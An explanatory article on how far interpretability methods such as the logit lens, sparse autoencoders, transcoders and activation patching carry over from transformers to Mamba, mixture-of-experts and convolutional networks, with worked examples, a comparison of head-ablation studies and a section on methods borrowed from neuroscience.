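# Portability of interpretability methods across neural network architectures

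## What is being carried over, and between which kinds of network

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability record the numbers inside a trained network and try to work out from them what the network computes. They built most of their methods around one kind of network at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) analyzed InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) then studied transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, and found that the details of their design required a quite different approach. Language models now also come in recurrent, state-space and mixture-of-experts designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether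 the usual concepts, tools and findings are specific to transformers.

Portability concerns how far an interpretability method made for one architecture gives correct explanations on another, and how much of the method researchers have to rebuild to use it there.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. A neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3 gets a sum of −2, so ReLU gives 0. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and each layer takes its input from the layers before it. The list of a layer's activations is a vector, which is a point in activation space, a space with one dimension per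 neuron.

A network's architecture is its fixed plan, which specifies the kinds of layers and how they connect. People choose the architecture before training, and training then sets the weights. The weights start at random values. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody decides during training what a given neuron will be for, and two networks with the same architecture but different random starts end up with different weights.

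### Where each kind of network keeps its information

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights (5 by 5 in parts of InceptionV1) at every position in the image, producing a map of where some pattern occurs. The network represents the image as stacks of these maps, which show edges and curves in the early layers and things like dog heads in the later ones.

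A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. There are two kinds of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its several heads gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to one, then uses those weights to combine information from their residual streams. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is made of ordinary neurons and processes each position separately. Because the vectors for all earlier tokens stay available, the amount of information a transformer stores grows with the length of the text.

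Recurrent networks have no such growing store. They read one token at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next, and anything they retain of the earlier text has to fit into that state. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, belong to the same family and compress the past into a state of fixed size. In Mamba, the current token influences how much of the old state is kept at each update. Mamba's layers also add their outputs to a residual stream, so the model carries information between layers in the stream and between tokens in the state. The recurrent state matters for interpretability because it blends earlier tokens together, whereas a transformer's attention weights show which earlier tokens a head drew on.

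In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some or all layers have many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Barez and colleagues give a range of 8 to 256 or more experts per layer. The residual stream in an MoE transformer works as it does in a standard transformer, but much of what the model learned is stored in experts that are inactive for any given token.

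### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that Olah and colleagues call curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. In this case, each neuron corresponds to one feature. More generally, researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

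Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours and two neurons. They assign red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart, and represent any colour as the sum of these vectors, each scaled by the amount of red, green or blue present. Different colours can then have the same representation. A dark red made of one third red and a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue are both represented by (1/3, 0). The ambiguity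 disappears if no more than two of red, green and blue ever occur together, but this restriction excludes salmon pink.

So superposition helps a network when features are sparse, that is, rarely present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a single feature.

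A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, a car-detecting neuron combines window features at the top of its patch of the image with wheel features at the bottom. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination of the two words into a prediction of "Prize".

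Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what changes. Setting the output of that attention head to zero should stop the model from predicting "Prize". Some researchers substitute the component's average activation instead, because zero is an arbitrary value for the rest of the network.

Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input, is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with the saved one, and check how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and state a fact about a location, so a shift points to a component that deals with the landmark. Ablating the same component could damage the output whether it deals with English, facts about locations, or the landmark.

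### Ideas, procedures, findings and artefacts

A claim that a method "works on" a new architecture can refer to the guiding idea, the procedure, the finding or the artefact, and some of these transfer better than others. An experiment in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes them easy to tell apart. Trott looked for "1-back" heads, attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token.

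- The guiding idea is that individual components of a network have recognisable jobs.
- The procedure is to run the model on ten English stories and to compute, for each head, the average attention weight that a token gives to its immediate predecessor.
- The finding is that such heads exist, and that they form at a certain stage of training.
- The artefact is the code, together with the resulting list for one particular model: layer 3, head 1, and so on.

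Trott applied the procedure to Pythia, a family of small language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random starts for each size and 16 snapshots from training. The procedure ran on all of them without change, and much of the finding also replicated. In all four sizes, 1-back attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, although it emerged somewhat earlier and peaked higher in larger models. The positions of the heads were much less consistent, even between networks that differed only in their random start.

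A list of head numbers from one of these models therefore does not identify the heads that do the same jobs in another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, the architecture does not favor head 1 over head 7 for a given job. Researchers have to repeat the search for each new model.

All of this happened within a single family of transformers. Mamba has no standard attention heads, so the averaging step can't be applied to it. Its components might still have specific functions, but someone would have to design another measurement to test this.

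Trained SAE dictionaries are artefacts in the same sense. The directions in a dictionary fitted to one network's activations have no set meaning in another's activation space. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) therefore uses separate dictionaries for the two models it compares, Mamba and Pythia. Retraining created a difficulty, because the Pythia dictionary was larger. This gave every Mamba feature more candidates for its closest match and may have inflated the apparent agreement between the models.

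Findings can also carry over in part. Trott proposes asking separately whether components in two models do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with similar neighbours, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. A report that two networks "share a circuit" could mean any of these. At minimum, it means that the components do the same job, which doesn't establish any of the other four similarities.

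### Three standards of success

The lowest standard is that the method's code runs on the new architecture and returns something a person can read. This is weak evidence, because interpretability methods return readable results even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to track human emotions. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, some activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations had some success at telling positive from negative.

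A statistical correction removes the stray correlations, but other cases are harder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from the trained models on both reconstruction of activations and automated interpretability. In automated interpretability, a language model describes each dictionary entry, and a score measures how well the description fits.

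A better standard is that the method beats a control, most obviously the same architecture with random weights, analysed in the same way. This control matters especially when a method moves to a new design, since the architecture and the input text shape activations even before training, and the method may be detecting only those effects. Trott's result meets this standard reasonably well, because the earliest snapshots come from networks with almost no training and the 1-back heads emerged only later.

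The result can depend on the measure, though. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs from a trained Pythia model with a billion weights to SAEs from a random network. The trained model's SAEs did much better on most of the tests that use labelled data, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random network's SAEs scored higher on one test, but *SAEBench* calls that comparison potentially misleading because the random network started from a much lower baseline.

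The most demanding standard is that the explanation predicts the effect of interventions. Olah and colleagues write that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change if they edit its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, holds that a feature is scientifically useful only if causal validation supports its interpretation. Trott's account of attention heads has not met this standard, and Trott says explicitly that attention patterns alone do not establish what a head does.

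Suppose we explain a behaviour by saying that component C needs signals from both A and B. Then corrupting A in an otherwise normal run should break the behaviour, while restoring A in an otherwise corrupted run should not bring it back. If either signal were enough, both results would be reversed. Correctly predicting both results is evidence for the explanation, because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

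Barez and colleagues measure a circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers ablate the circuit. For example, if a model's score falls from 90 to 30, necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they leave the circuit alone and overwrite everything outside it. Both scores should be compared with those for randomly chosen components of the same total size. Perfect scores are rare, and they say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

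Redundancy is one reason for the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are normally inactive on a task but make up for roughly 70% of the lost effect when a researcher ablates the main head. An explanation that omits the backup heads can be right about the main head and still predict far too large a drop. Studies that use interventions also need a random-network control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks.

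## What each interpretability method assumes about a network

An interpretability method can explain a network correctly only if the network has the structure the method relies on. Some requirements concern the architecture, such as whether the network has attention heads, and a researcher can check these before running anything. Others concern what training produced, such as whether features correspond to directions in activation space, and checking these takes an experiment on each new network.

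### Adding up contributions to an output

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A transformer computes the logits by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The logit for "Paris" is the dot product of the stream with the "Paris" row, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

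The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to estimate what the model would predict if the computation stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of a single layer or head, to measure how much that component adds to a logit. Both methods depend on addition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream is the sum of the outputs of all previous components, so researchers can split the final prediction into one contribution from each.

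Suppose a model's stream has two dimensions and the "Paris" row is (1, 3). The stream starts as the token's embedding, (1, 0), and two layers each add a vector to it.

| Component | Vector it adds | Direct contribution to "Paris" | Stream so far | Logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 2) | 7 | (2, 2) | 8 |
| Layer 2 | (0, −1) | −3 | (2, 1) | 5 |

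The contributions 1, 7 and −3 sum to the final logit of 5, and the logit lens gives the running total. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides each head's contribution among those tokens.

If layer 2 is instead a gate that multiplies the whole stream by 0.5, the final stream is (1, 1) and the logit is 4. Removing the embedding lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing layer 1 lowers it by 3.5, which together account for all 4. Setting the gate to 0 also lowers the logit by 4, so the three effects sum to 8, twice the actual logit. Setting the gate to 1 instead, so that it has no effect, raises the logit from 4 to 8. By that measure the gate contributes −4 and the three effects sum to 0.

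One can make the numbers add up by assigning 1 to the embedding and 7 to layer 1, which is what they would contribute without the gate, and then assigning −4 to the gate. But layer 1's value of 7 then no longer matches the effect of removing it from the running network, which is 3.5.

Researchers usually work around this by recording the gate's value on one input and treating it as a constant. The contributions are then 0.5 and 3.5, which sum to 4, but the analysis no longer covers how the network set the gate. Researchers already make a similar simplification with ordinary transformers, which rescale the stream before each layer and before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues treat this normalisation as multiplication by a single number for any given input. That number depends on the whole stream, so it can change when a researcher intervenes on the stream.

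A gate inside a layer causes fewer problems, because the layer can still add its output to the residual stream. This is the case for the gated MLPs in many recent transformers, where each neuron multiplies two numbers. Mamba's layers also add their outputs to the stream, but inside them an early token's contribution to the state depends on every later token, since each one affects how much of the old state is kept.

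The logit lens assumes that each layer adds to its input and that earlier layers use the same directions as the output layer. If a network stores "Paris" along one direction and only the last layer rotates it into the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to "Paris", the lens returns nonsense at the earlier layers even though the information is there. Something like this seems to happen in practice, even without a change of architecture. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, both ordinary transformers, and fits a learned translation for each layer instead.

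Direct logit attribution has a related weakness, because some components affect the output mainly through later components. For example, a head might help a later head find the right token to attend to. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) points out that multiplying such a component's output by the unembedding matrix captures only a side effect, and criticizes the many studies that do this anyway because the results look plausible.

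### Neurons, attention patterns and sparse directions

Neuron-level analysis assumes that individual axes of the activation space mean something. There is reason to expect this in an MLP, because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so researchers say that such a space has a privileged basis.

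Nothing in the design of the residual stream singles out its axes. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same model. In theory, then, a single coordinate should be no more meaningful than a random direction. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from evidence that this is false in practice and looks for the cause. It rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors, and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. If that is right, whether single coordinates are worth studying depends partly on the training algorithm, which a description of the architecture leaves out.

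Attention-pattern analysis requires heads that assign weights to positions, which convolutional networks and Mamba don't have. Even in a transformer, the pattern shows only where a head attends. Zhang and colleagues separate a head's query and key weights, which determine where it attends, from its value and output weights, which determine what information it moves. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore write different information to the residual stream.

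An SAE assumes almost nothing about the architecture, since it needs only a collection of activation vectors. Zhang and colleagues list the residual stream, neuron activations, attention outputs and MLP outputs as places to attach one. The stronger assumption is that each activation is approximately a sum of a few fixed directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weaker claim that some concepts are represented this way, but they also cite counterexamples, and some recurrent networks use nonlinear codes. Training an SAE on such a network would still produce a dictionary, with no indication from the procedure that the assumption had failed.

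Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two SAEs on the same network from different random starts, often fewer than 50% of the features match. A mismatch between a transformer's SAE dictionary and Mamba's is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the architectures unless it exceeds the mismatch between two dictionaries for the same model.

### Imitating a layer and swapping activations

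A transcoder is an auxiliary network that uses sparse features to imitate how a layer maps inputs to outputs. Researchers designed it for MLPs, which compute each position's output from that position's input alone. Attention and recurrent layers also use earlier tokens, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

Transcoder-based circuit analysis avoids this problem by leaving attention unexplained. The best-known version uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. For a given prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer, so that the substitute model matches the original exactly. Barez and colleagues report that without these aids, the substitute for an 18-layer transformer agreed with the original's top prediction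 on only about half of the prompts. A recurrent network has no attention pattern to freeze, so researchers would have to choose which part of its state update to hold fixed instead. They would also need to train the transcoders from scratch, which took roughly 3,844 GPU-hours for the 9-billion-weight model Gemma-2-9B.

Activation patching needs two runs that go through the same sequence of computations, with positions that correspond. In the Louvre and Colosseum example, the two names may split into different numbers of tokens, which would shift every later position and force the researcher to decide which activation replaces which. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch may also change the computation itself by altering which experts the later layers use. The standard definition of a circuit assumes a graph without loops. For networks that reuse a layer, researchers can satisfy this assumption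 by treating each pass through the layer as a separate component.

| Method | What it needs | Where the requirement fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | An additive stream that uses the output layer's directions throughout | InceptionV1, which has no residual stream; also BLOOM and GPT-Neo, despite their standard design |
| Direct logit attribution | Components whose outputs add up, with normalisation held fixed | Networks in which one component multiplies another's output |
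| Attention-pattern analysis | Heads that assign weights to positions | Convolutional networks, Mamba |
| Neuron-level analysis | A privileged basis | The residual stream, in theory |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations that are sparse sums of directions | Any network with non-linear codes, whatever its architecture |
| Transcoder | A layer that works on each position separately | Attention layers, recurrent layers |
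| Activation patching | The same computation graph in both runs, with matching positions | Mixture-of-experts models, if the patch changes the routing |

### Grouped-query and multi-head attention

Even when a method's formal requirements are all met, its results can be hard to compare between two transformers. The best example is how attention heads share weights.

An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and the earlier ones, then uses the weights to combine value vectors from the same tokens. In multi-head attention, the original design, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head, which saves memory. Code that analyses individual heads can usually handle this sharing. *Measuring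 Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) analyses a model with 14 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer by repeating the shared weights so that every query head has a copy.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, asked whether the design affects how many heads a circuit uses. The comparison covers three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Each model did three tasks:

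- In name identification, the model has to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary".
- In induction, it sees a random sequence in which A is followed by B, and has to predict B when A comes up again.
- In factual recall, it completes statements such as "The capital of France is".

Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the performance.

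| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Factual recall, facts the model itself knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Factual recall, facts all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that circuits concentrate in one or two heads under grouped-query attention and spread over tens to hundreds under multi-head attention, but some of the results don't fit this pattern. Name identification takes only two to five heads in Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, and induction takes six in the larger Qwen models, which use grouped-query attention. The smallest Pythia couldn't do the induction task, so its reported "over 20" isn't a circuit size. For the smallest Qwen on factual recall, the paper reports eight removals in the text but one in the table.

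A bigger problem is that "one head" is a different unit in each family. Venkatesh notes in an appendix that ablating a key-value head disables every query head that shares it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so ablating one key-value head can disable half of a layer's query heads. The rankings are consistent with this, since the five most important heads for name identification in each Qwen model all belong to a single key-value group.

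Measuring heads as a share of each model's total changes the comparison. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 key-value heads. Name identification takes 0.5% of the heads in Pythia and 1.8% of the key-value heads in Qwen, so by this measure it is more concentrated in Pythia. Induction takes 5.7% in Pythia and up to 10.7% in Qwen, depending on how many of the six removals hit the same group. Only factual recall still looks clearly more concentrated in Qwen, at 1.8% against 13% in Pythia for the facts that all models in the family know.

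It is also unclear whether the dominant Qwen heads belong to circuits for these particular tasks. The same head in the first attention layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B ranks highest for both name identification and factual recall. Venkatesh's control shows that removing a random middle-layer head does no harm, but the first-layer head could still matter for nearly everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) found three heads that appear in the circuits for all six tasks it studied. One is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token such as the first one, largely regardless of content.

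Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, seem to find the opposite pattern, in which single heads matter more under multi-head attention. They zeroed individual heads at three depths in six models and counted how many answers changed on 30 problems that had been answered correctly. Zeroing the most important head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models they label multi-head and 20% in the two they label grouped-query.

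The two studies measure different things. Venkatesh counts the removals needed to break one specific skill, while Usama and Chang look for the largest effect of any single tested head on general reasoning problems, which they say reflects that head's general importance. This difference isn't enough to reconcile the results, because if a model depends heavily on one head, both tests should detect it.

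The conflict disappears because most of the multi-head labels are wrong. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists grouped-query attention for both the 1.5B and 3B models, and *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) gives the same head counts for the 1.5B model. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, all eight query heads share a single key-value head, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024). That leaves SmolLM-1.7B, at 46.7%, as the only possible multi-head model in the group. The five models that share keys and values range from 20% to 63.3%. The highest figure comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Venkatesh correctly uses as a grouped-query model. Usama and Chang's data therefore show that models differ in how much they depend on single heads, but not that the type of attention is responsible.

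Venkatesh's data don't settle the question either, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Such a study would have to specify exactly how it removes a head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) compared two implementations of zeroing a head in GPT-2 small, including a corrected one that acts before the projection that combines the heads' outputs. The two implementations gave almost uncorrelated importance scores (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

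### Transfer beyond transformers

Barez and colleagues consider the goals of interpretability research largely independent of architecture, but note that nearly all the representative work is on transformers. They think "at least a few" techniques can transfer to other architectures, citing steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour), tuned lenses, fact editing and evaluations of circuit analysis, which researchers have adapted to state-space and vision-language models "with varying success". They also mention early theoretical work suggesting that several findings about transformers reflect general properties of neural networks, though which findings do so remains open.

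The gaps that Barez and colleagues describe differ by architecture. Circuit analysis began in convolutional networks, but circuits defined by attention heads and MLPs don't transfer directly to them, and there are few large studies of modern convolutional networks. They suggest that such networks might have more modular circuits than transformers, because each convolution uses only a small neighbourhood of its input. For recurrent and state-space models, they ask how the state stores information, whether it uses superposition, and how to trace a cause through a long series of updates.

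Diffusion language models may contain a transformer, with the heads and layers that the usual tools require, but they fill in several positions at once over repeated steps. Many interpretability experiments measure success by the next token, for instance whether a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model may produce that word together with the rest of the answer and revise both in later steps, so researchers need a different measure to run the same experiment.

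## Neuroscience methods applied to artificial neural networks

Neuron-level analysis, ablation and sparse autoencoders all have forerunners in neuroscience. Neuroscientists developed their methods for brains, which have no attention heads or residual stream, so these methods depend little on a network's architecture. They need only units whose activity a researcher can measure and, for lesions, a way to switch some of those units off. They are therefore easy to run on almost any network, but their results can still be misleading.

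### Tuning curves and lesions

A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to each of a range of stimuli. For example, a neuroscientist might show an animal bars at different angles and find that a cell in its visual cortex fires most for vertical ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe such recordings as the standard first step in studying nervous systems. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) credits the first quantitative comparison between artificial and biological networks to researchers who trained a small network on a sensorimotor task and found that its hidden units had tuning curves like those of neurons in the parietal cortex of macaques.

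To compare many units at once, researchers reduce each curve to a number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience for networks that sort images into classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class.

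Since Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century, neuropsychologists have inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Ablation applies the same reasoning to artificial neural networks. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries et al., 2026) traces the practice to 1991, when Hinton and Shallice damaged small networks and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder.

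Two years later, Plaut and Shallice used the same approach to produce a double dissociation by damaging a network that had no separate modules. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. The result undermined the common inference that this pattern shows A and B have separate modules in the brain.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

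Each simple cell in the primary visual cortex responds to edges of a certain orientation and scale in a small part of the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain this selectivity using the statistics of natural images. Earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which images vary most. A companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996), showed that this method doesn't produce a full set of patterns resembling simple cells.

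Their alternative was sparse coding. The model describes each image patch x as a sum of patterns φ_i from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by a coefficient a_i, and tries to minimise

‖x − Σ a_i φ_i‖² + λ Σ S(a_i)

The first term of the sparse coding objective is the reconstruction error. The second penalises coefficients that are far from zero, so the model learns patterns that let it describe any one patch using only a few. Trained on natural scenes, the model learned small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to those that drive simple cells. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions, which forces the patterns to overlap. Under the superposition hypothesis, features in a neural network overlap for the same reason.

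Like Olshausen and Field's model of image patches, an SAE aims for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but its input is a network's activation vector. Their model finds the coefficients for each patch by solving a small optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them all in one pass through a trained encoder. This takes much less computation but can miss the best combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites their 1997 paper, and both *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cite their 1996 paper. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) brings the method back to neuroscience by matching SAE units from an image model to regions of the human brain.

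Neuroscientists had already recorded from simple cells, so Olshausen and Field could check their 1996 model's dictionary against independent data. SAEs on language models lack this check because nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model. The 1996 result also suggests why Heap and colleagues' SAEs did so well on networks with random weights, since sparse coding found meaningful structure in raw images without a trained network to analyse.

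### Selective units and their importance

If a unit's tuning reveals its function, removing units tuned to a single class should harm performance more than removing other units. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer convolutional network for ImageNet. They set units to zero and compared the resulting rise in test error with each unit's selectivity.

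In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Selective units in the ImageNet network were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They added that the result might not hold for simpler features, since they had measured selectivity for whole classes.

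Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the average by 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's overall importance, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class quite well.

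Leavitt and Morcos had a different objection, which applies to both studies. Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place, and if several units do the same job, removing one may have no effect. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse, while penalising it raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network by more than 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%.

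Selective units may appear because they help a network early in training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell. Removing selective units also did more damage during this period than later. Penalising selectivity from the start hurt the final network, while penalising it from the fifth epoch made little difference. The harm from early penalties contrasts with the gains Leavitt and Morcos obtained by penalising selectivity in smaller networks and datasets, but the results suggest that many selective units in a finished network are left over from early training. In the last layers, however, selective units stayed important throughout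 training.

A tuning curve is therefore better evidence of what a unit might affect than of how much it matters. The bed unit's tuning correctly suggests that removing it will make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, but the tuning doesn't show that performance on most other places will barely fall. Tuning can also be more informative for groups of units than for single units. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies Topo-Omni, a model in which units with similar tuning cluster together. Pushing 15% of its face-selective units towards "face" made the model identify a face in nearly every stimulus.

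Many neurons in language models don't have a tuning that anyone can summarise. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 in words. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well (a correlation of at least 0.8), but failed for the vast majority.

### What experimenters can do to a network but not to a brain

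A neuroscientist records from a small sample of neurons, so unrecorded cells may be responsible for the computation being studied. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that they can also measure both the selectivity and the importance of each one.

Brains are noisy and never in quite the same state twice. By contrast, a network with fixed weights produces essentially the same activations every time it is given the same input and settings, so any meaningful change after an intervention is due to the intervention.

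Brain lesions are also crude, and the brain reorganises around them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region stops a finch from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region is indispensable. In an artificial network, researchers can remove exactly one unit, prevent any relearning and then put the unit back. They can also rerun the entire training with one thing changed, as Leavitt and Morcos did.

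Some objections remain. When a head is ablated, backup heads can compensate within the same run, without relearning. Testing components one at a time misses their combined effects, and testing every combination is impossible because the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B have more than 10^115 subsets. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between the two fields, cites results showing that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It also warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention ties a function to the wrong part of a network. These methods also fell short when Jonas and Kording applied them to a simulated microprocessor, despite full access to it.

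### Understanding the learning rule instead of the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from the fact that researchers have complete access to artificial networks but still can't explain how one tells a cat from a dog. Yet the code that defines and trains such a network can take fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it.

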